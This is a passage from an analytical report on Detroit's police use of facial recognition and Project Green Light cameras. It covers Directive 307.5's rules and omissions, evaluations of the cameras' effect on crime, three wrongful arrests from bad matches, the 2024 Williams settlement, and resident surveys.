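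The standard for starting a search is a bigger problem. The directive defines reasonable suspicion as facts that would convince a prudent person "that criminality is at hand." But it kept the test that Eric Williams of the Detroit Justice Center had criticized in June, which let police search for people they did not suspect of anything. Clare Garvie, who co-wrote the Georgetown report, told WXYZ that police forces use facial recognition to find witnesses, victims and associates. Identifying a witness to a murder may well be worthwhile, but Craig had mostly defended the software as a way of finding suspects.

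Carter said that the police had adopted at least 23 suggested changes, which is as many as the staff's final list contained. The directive does include many of them:

- It states a limited purpose and defines the eligible crimes.
- It bans live scanning, mobile use and predictive analysis, which means using the software to forecast future events.
- It requires the Board's approval for every change to the policy, and notice of software upgrades and planned contract changes.
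- It makes outside police forces sign an agreement and follow the same limits.
- It adds rules on data security and on logging searches.

The police adopted other recommendations only in part. The staff wanted them to report any violation to the Board and elected officials within four hours. The directive gives them 24 hours and applies that deadline only to violations of the section on protests and discrimination; other confirmed violations can wait for the weekly report. The annual report must cover lawsuits and how often the software helped, but the police don't have to weigh its costs or say how often they sought a warrant, as the staff had proposed. The police also did not adopt Hicks and White's recommendations to ban sharing facial recognition information with immigration agencies and to require audits for accuracy and racial bias.

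The most important omission was a sentence on arrests. The staff wanted the policy to say that a match "does not establish probable cause for an arrest." Police must have probable cause to arrest someone. The directive calls a match an investigative lead and tells detectives to investigate further, but it does not mention arrests. Craig had repeatedly promised that officers could not make an arrest on a match alone, and the directive could easily have included that rule. Its omission left detectives to decide how much further investigation was enough.

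Opponents had other reasons for rejecting the directive. Williams accepted that the new rules were much more restrictive, but he asked why anyone should trust the police now when they had previously said that the old rules were fine. Burton wanted the Board to wait for studies showing that the software could accurately identify people of color, a concern that no rule about eligible crimes would address. The ACLU of Michigan's *ACLU Statement on Detroit Board of Police Commissioners’ Thursday Vote* (2019) criticized the Board for voting without public comment, and the ACLU filed a request for records of how the police had used the technology.

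### Who should decide

Burton told Metro Times that opponents would take their fight to Lansing, the state capital. The two bills that DCTP and its allies supported were already before the legislature, but neither became law. House Bill 4810, from the Detroit representative Isaac Robinson, would have imposed the five-year suspension, and Senate Bill 342 would have imposed the ban.

At the June 13 hearing, Mary Sheffield, the city council's president pro tem, had proposed that the city not pay for, acquire or use surveillance technology until residents had been able to debate it, and that the safeguards be legally enforceable. "I am for technology, but I am also for protecting the civil rights" of Detroiters, she said. The council was considering an ordinance that would give its members a role in these decisions and regular data to check whether the police were respecting civil liberties.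 More than a dozen American cities already had similar oversight, she said.

Her proposal left open whether Detroit should use facial recognition, since a council could debate the technology in public and then either ban it or approve everything the police wanted. But the proposal addressed a problem that Directive 307.5 could not fix, which was that the Board was writing rules for software the city had bought two years earlier. By then, rejecting the software meant giving up a tool that detectives already used and taxpayers had paid for. Craig came close to conceding the point when he said that in hindsight he would have gone to the Board first.

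An ordinance would also bind the police more firmly than a directive, which the Board can change with a single vote. But the council did not pass one until 2021, and residents had some reason to doubt the council because it had approved the DataWorks Plus contract after questioning police officials about it. Joanna Underwood, a member of the commission revising the city charter, reminded the June hearing that the council had approved the contract without seeing a policy.

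## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

### Do the cameras cut crime?

On its website, the city credited Project Green Light with reducing violent crime since 2015 by 48 percent at the first eight sites and 23 percent at all sites. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes. Shootings fell 27 percent across Detroit between 2011–15 and 2016–19, according to *Project Greenlight Detroit* (Circo, Werdlow Rogers and colleagues, 2020), Michigan State University's evaluation of the program. Police were running several other anti-violence programs at the time. They had also picked the first gas stations because of violence there, and violence at a place often falls after an unusually bad year even if nobody intervenes.

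The crime counts at each site are also small. The businesses that joined in 2016 averaged less than one violent crime a year on their premises from 2017 to 2019. If the first eight were typical of that group, they had about seven a year in total, so a few more or fewer incidents would change the percentage a lot.

A fairer test compares Green Light sites with similar places that had not joined. CrimeSolutions, a U.S. Justice Department website that rates crime programs, describes two journal studies that made this comparison. Giovanni Circo and Edmund McGarrell matched 87 businesses that joined in 2016 with 201 that had not, using past crime and neighborhood characteristics such as poverty. They counted crimes within 200 feet of each business from 2015 through 2017 and found no significant effect on violent crime or on disorder, a category that includes drug possession and public drunkenness.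 WDET's *Justice Department gives Detroit crime reduction programs ‘no effects’ ratings* reports that property crime fell significantly after a year compared with the matched businesses.

Michigan State's 2020 evaluation covered the 623 sites that joined from 2017 to 2019. It compared them with 1,136 commercial properties that had each recorded at least one crime in those years, and counted only crimes on the property or within 10 feet. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the comparison properties from the change at the Green Light sites. By this measure, violent crime barely changed, and the margin of error was small enough to make a real drop of 23 percent unlikely. Total reported crime rose by about one incident per site per year, and most of the increase was property crime.

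Circo and colleagues think that owners were reporting more minor crimes because they expected the police to come, and some owners told them this. Their explanation is plausible, but according to CrimeSolutions, calls from the public in the earlier study stayed about the same at Green Light and comparison businesses, while calls initiated by officers went up. Extra police visits may therefore explain more of the increase than extra reporting by owners.

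In a 2023 reanalysis, Circo's team grouped the sites by the quarter in which they joined, because staggered start dates can distort the simpler method. The team again found no significant effect on violence, or on disorder. CrimeSolutions rates the program "Ineffective" for both and says there is too little evidence to rate its effect on property crime.

Supporters can point to carjackings, which fell 46 percent at Green Light sites, from 28 in 2017 to 15 in 2019. At the comparison properties, they fell 21 percent, from 14 to 11. If carjackings at the Green Light sites had fallen by the same percentage, there would have been about 22 in 2019. Seven fewer carjackings would be a real benefit, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The evaluation's summary describes the fall as more impressive because the program was growing, but the count already included sites that had not joined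 yet.

The evidence that Green Light helps solve crimes is better. Police made arrests in 38 percent of carjackings at Green Light sites, compared with 19 percent elsewhere, and in 15 percent of robberies, compared with 11 percent. The difference in arrest rates for homicides could have been chance, but the increase in the arrest rate for serious violent crimes taken together was statistically significant. Video probably helped, though Green Light sites also got faster responses and more visits from officers. The study did not measure what facial recognition added, and it had too few finished cases to show much about convictions.

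Circo and colleagues called continued enrollment the strongest sign of the program's success. But owners were paying for priority on 911 calls as well as cameras, so enrollment is weak evidence that crime fell. McGarrell was more cautious in Gov1's *Study*, where he said the evaluation was not "the conclusive end-all, thumbs up or thumbs down." On violent crime, though, no test that used a comparison group has supported the city's claim.

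### Does human review catch errors?

The MIT study that the civil rights coalition cited in 2019 was *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial software that guesses whether a face is male or female. The software misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Police searches involve a different task, deciding whether two pictures show the same person. *Gender Shades* gave good reason to ask whether matching software had similar problems, but it did not test for them.

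In December 2019, Patrick Grother and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published test results for 189 facial recognition algorithms. When the software compared pairs of photographs, the rate of false positives (matches between two different people) was often 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others. In searches of American mug shots, many algorithms produced the most false positives for Black women.

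Some search algorithms had no detectable gap. NIST also rated one from NEC, a supplier of Detroit's matching software, among the most accurate it had tested. Those tests used mug shots, which are much better pictures than blurry video, so they do not show how Detroit's version performed on such video. NIST's later tests have found far lower error rates in the leading algorithms, though many still produce more false matches for some groups, often women and people from parts of Africa and Asia.

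Even software that was equally accurate for all races would make most of its mistakes on Black people if the police mostly used it to search for Black people. Police reports for the first half of 2020 showed that at least 68 of 70 searches were for Black people.

Craig answered that trained analysts would catch the errors. He conceded in June 2020 that the software alone would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time. This was an estimate, not a test result, but it shows how much the police relied on the analysts. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested how well people do this kind of work. When shown the software's candidates for an adult face, students and passport officers chose wrongly more than half the time. Specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better, so Craig was right that training can help,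 but they still made many mistakes.

Three arrests in Detroit show what happened when a bad match got past the analysts. All three people were Black.

Michael Oliver's case began in May 2019, when a man grabbed a teacher's phone and threw it. Police ran a facial recognition search on a frame from the phone's own video, not from a Green Light camera, and Oliver came up as a lead. The teacher then picked him out of a photo lineup. Police arrested Oliver that July, although he had tattoos on his arms and the man in the video had none visible. Directive 307.5 was not yet in force. A court later dismissed the case, and Oliver sued.

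In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family over watches stolen from a Shinola store in October 2018. They held him for about 30 hours. In March 2019, a state police analyst had run a facial recognition search on an image of the suspect, which returned Williams's old driver's license photo. The image apparently came from the store's own security system rather than Green Light. Detroit police then put the license photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft.

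By then the directive had been in force for almost four months, but the search and the lineup predated it. Its limits on eligible crimes would have ruled out a search over shoplifting, and probably the search that led to Oliver, since prosecutors charged him with larceny. This supports the case for written rules, but the police could also have reviewed their older leads before making arrests based on them.

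The rules did cover Porcha Woodruff's case. Police arrested her for a robbery and carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. The image came from a gas station's surveillance video, though it is unclear whether the station was part of Green Light. The search returned a mug shot of Woodruff from 2015, and the victim picked her out of a lineup that used the same picture. Nobody had described the woman in the video as pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the charges about a month later, and Woodruff sued the city.

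James White, by then the police chief, blamed poor detective work rather than the software. He was right that the detective should have checked more, but the police had defended the software on the grounds that detectives would make those checks.

In all three cases, the police wrongly treated a lineup as independent confirmation of the match. A witness may choose someone from a lineup because that person resembles the suspect, which is also why the software produced the match. Adding more analysts would not fix this, because they would be judging the same resemblance. Police needed another kind of evidence, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or a check of where the person had been.

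### Can oversight hold?

Under the June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, police may not arrest someone based only on a facial recognition lead, or on a lead followed by a lineup. The Board had left this rule out in 2019. Police also need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they can hold the lineup. Officers must be trained on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color. The city paid Williams $300,000.

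The settlement also required an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. The audit matters because the three known cases came to light only after the people arrested challenged their arrests. Someone who pleaded guilty to avoid a longer sentence might never have learned that police had used facial recognition.

The steep fall in searches by 2025 is the best evidence that rules can restrain the police. It also weakens the argument that detectives need the software, though a count of searches does not measure how many useful leads they gave up.

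Opponents can reply that it took a lawsuit to get these rules, and that the court can enforce them for only four years. After that, the rules will again depend on the police, the Board and whoever monitors them.

Detroit's 2021 ordinance requires a department that wants a new surveillance technology to publish a report on what the technology does, what it costs and how the city will handle the data. Residents then get a hearing before the council votes. This addresses the complaint that the city bought facial recognition first and wrote the rules later. But the ordinance does not require the council to reject technology that doesn't work, and it came after the city had built most of its system.

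The argument has since spread to other tools. Detroitography's *Map* (2026) describes license plate readers from the company Flock near expressways and major intersections. These cameras record passing cars, so they can help police follow someone's movements without identifying a face. Directive 307.5 does not cover them. In August 2026, CBS News' *Use of license plate readers in Metro Detroit under scrutiny* reported that Michigan lawmakers from both parties had introduced bills to limit how police use and share the data. The ACLU of Michigan supported the bills.

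By October, Detroit's future use of Flock cameras was still unsettled, according to CBS News' *Questions remain over the future of Flock camera use in Detroit*. Flock said a tool to help audit searches would become mandatory by the end of the year. Audits could expose an officer who looks up a car for no good reason, but they would not limit how many cars the cameras record.

Mary Sheffield, who is now mayor, called for stronger oversight as a council member in 2019 but did not oppose the technology itself, so Green Light could continue under her. The program had more than 900 sites in 2024, up from about 550 when Petty first spoke to the Board.

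Sheffield's administration also had to deal with ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. Blake (2026) argued in *Expanding and investing in evidence-based programs, not surveillance, will make Detroit safer* that the city should not renew the $2 million contract. He said it should spend more on summer programs for young people, mental health responders and community violence intervention, in which trusted local people try to stop disputes from turning violent. Detroitography calls community violence intervention Detroit's most successful effort against crime.

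These programs deserve the same scrutiny as the cameras. The Justice Department gave Detroit's Ceasefire, another program aimed at gang and group violence, the same "no effects" rating as Green Light, according to WDET. Ceasefire is a separate program, so its rating does not settle whether these programs work. But spending less on surveillance will not make the city safer unless whatever replaces it works.

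### What do residents want?

Most of the people who spoke at the Board's meetings in the summer of 2019 opposed facial recognition. While promoting ShotSpotter in 2022, Duggan said that he was "in neighborhood meetings all the time" and that Detroiters were "overwhelmingly in favor" of such surveillance, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. But organizers had brought many opponents to the Board's meetings, and people who attend a mayor's neighborhood meetings may be more sympathetic to his policies than other residents are.

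Surveys that select addresses at random avoid much of this problem. The Detroit Metro Area Communities Study's *DMACS Wave 15 Toplines* (2023) reports a University of Michigan survey of 2,332 residents in summer 2022. Forty-seven percent were comfortable with police using facial recognition in investigations and 41 percent were uncomfortable. On Green Light, 47 percent said more cameras in their neighborhood would make them feel safer, 40 percent said they would make no difference and 4 percent said they would feel less safe.

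The wording of the facial recognition question may have made people more favorable to the software. It included the statement that the software "tells the police the identity of people who match the crime suspect," but not that a match could be wrong. Only 63 percent had known that Detroit police used the software, so this description was probably most of what many people knew about it. The survey also took place before Woodruff's arrest.

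The university asked a different question in 2025. The Detroit Metro Area Communities Study's *DMACS Wave 22 Toplines* (2025) reports that 38 percent supported the city using AI, including facial recognition, to identify crime suspects, and 39 percent opposed it. Fifty-five percent agreed that it could harm some residents even if it helped others. Only 429 people got this version of the survey, too few for a one-point gap to show which view was more common. Because the wording changed, the results also can't show how much opinion had shifted since 2022.

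The Ford School's *Detroiters cautious about government use of AI, U-M survey finds* (2026) reports that identifying suspects drew the most opposition of the five uses in the survey. But 37 percent opposed using AI to manage water and wastewater, so much of the opposition may have been to AI in general, or to the city using it. Meanwhile, 57 percent supported using facial recognition on video to find missing children. That use sounds closer to live scanning than anything the police said they were doing, yet it had much more support. The purpose seems to matter to residents at least as much as the technology.

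Petty and her allies argued that surveillance would fall hardest on Black residents. However, *Perceptions of Policing Surveillance Technologies in Detroit* (Lu, Moy and colleagues, 2024) found that Black residents in the 2022 survey were slightly more likely than others to say that Green Light cameras made them feel safer. Black women over 60 were the most positive about the cameras. Comfort with facial recognition did not differ significantly between Black and other residents. The paper's figures show that Black women under 40 were more comfortable with it than older Black women, but its summary reports the opposite.

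Lu and colleagues warn against reading these answers as approval. They also worked with 22 Black residents of the east side, mostly older women with low incomes, and sum up the residents' attitude as "better than nothing." Many doubted that cameras could stop an attack but hoped the footage might help catch the attacker. Some knew about the mistaken arrests and worried that the software would confuse Black faces.

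This helps explain the survey results but doesn't reverse them. One resident said of the cameras, "I'd rather have them than not have them." She might well have preferred a safer neighborhood with better housing, as DCTP proposed, but if the only choice was whether to keep the cameras, she would have kept them. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited these residents through two community organizations, so their views may not be typical even of the east side.

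Detroiters have generally wanted more police too. Suffolk University (2021) found that residents would feel safer with more officers rather than fewer by nine to one, and only 4 percent named police reform as the city's biggest issue. The Detroit Metro Area Communities Study (2021) found a smaller gap, with 42 percent saying a greater police presence in their neighborhood would make them feel safer and 10 percent saying less safe. Many people evidently thought it would make little difference. Asking them to choose between more and fewer officers tends to hide that view.

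Many Detroiters wanted more police, but in the same 2021 survey, 68 percent wanted the civilian oversight board to be able to investigate and discipline officers, according to the University of Michigan's *Majority of Detroiters want police reform, many also want increased police presence*. Rodd Monts of the ACLU of Michigan said he sympathized with residents who supported Green Light because they felt unsafe, but that Detroiters had not been demanding facial recognition when the city bought it in 2017. The surveys came years later, so they cannot test his claim. They do suggest that neither side at the hearings spoke for most of the city, since few residents felt threatened by the cameras, but facial recognition did not have the overwhelming support that Duggan claimed for police surveillance.
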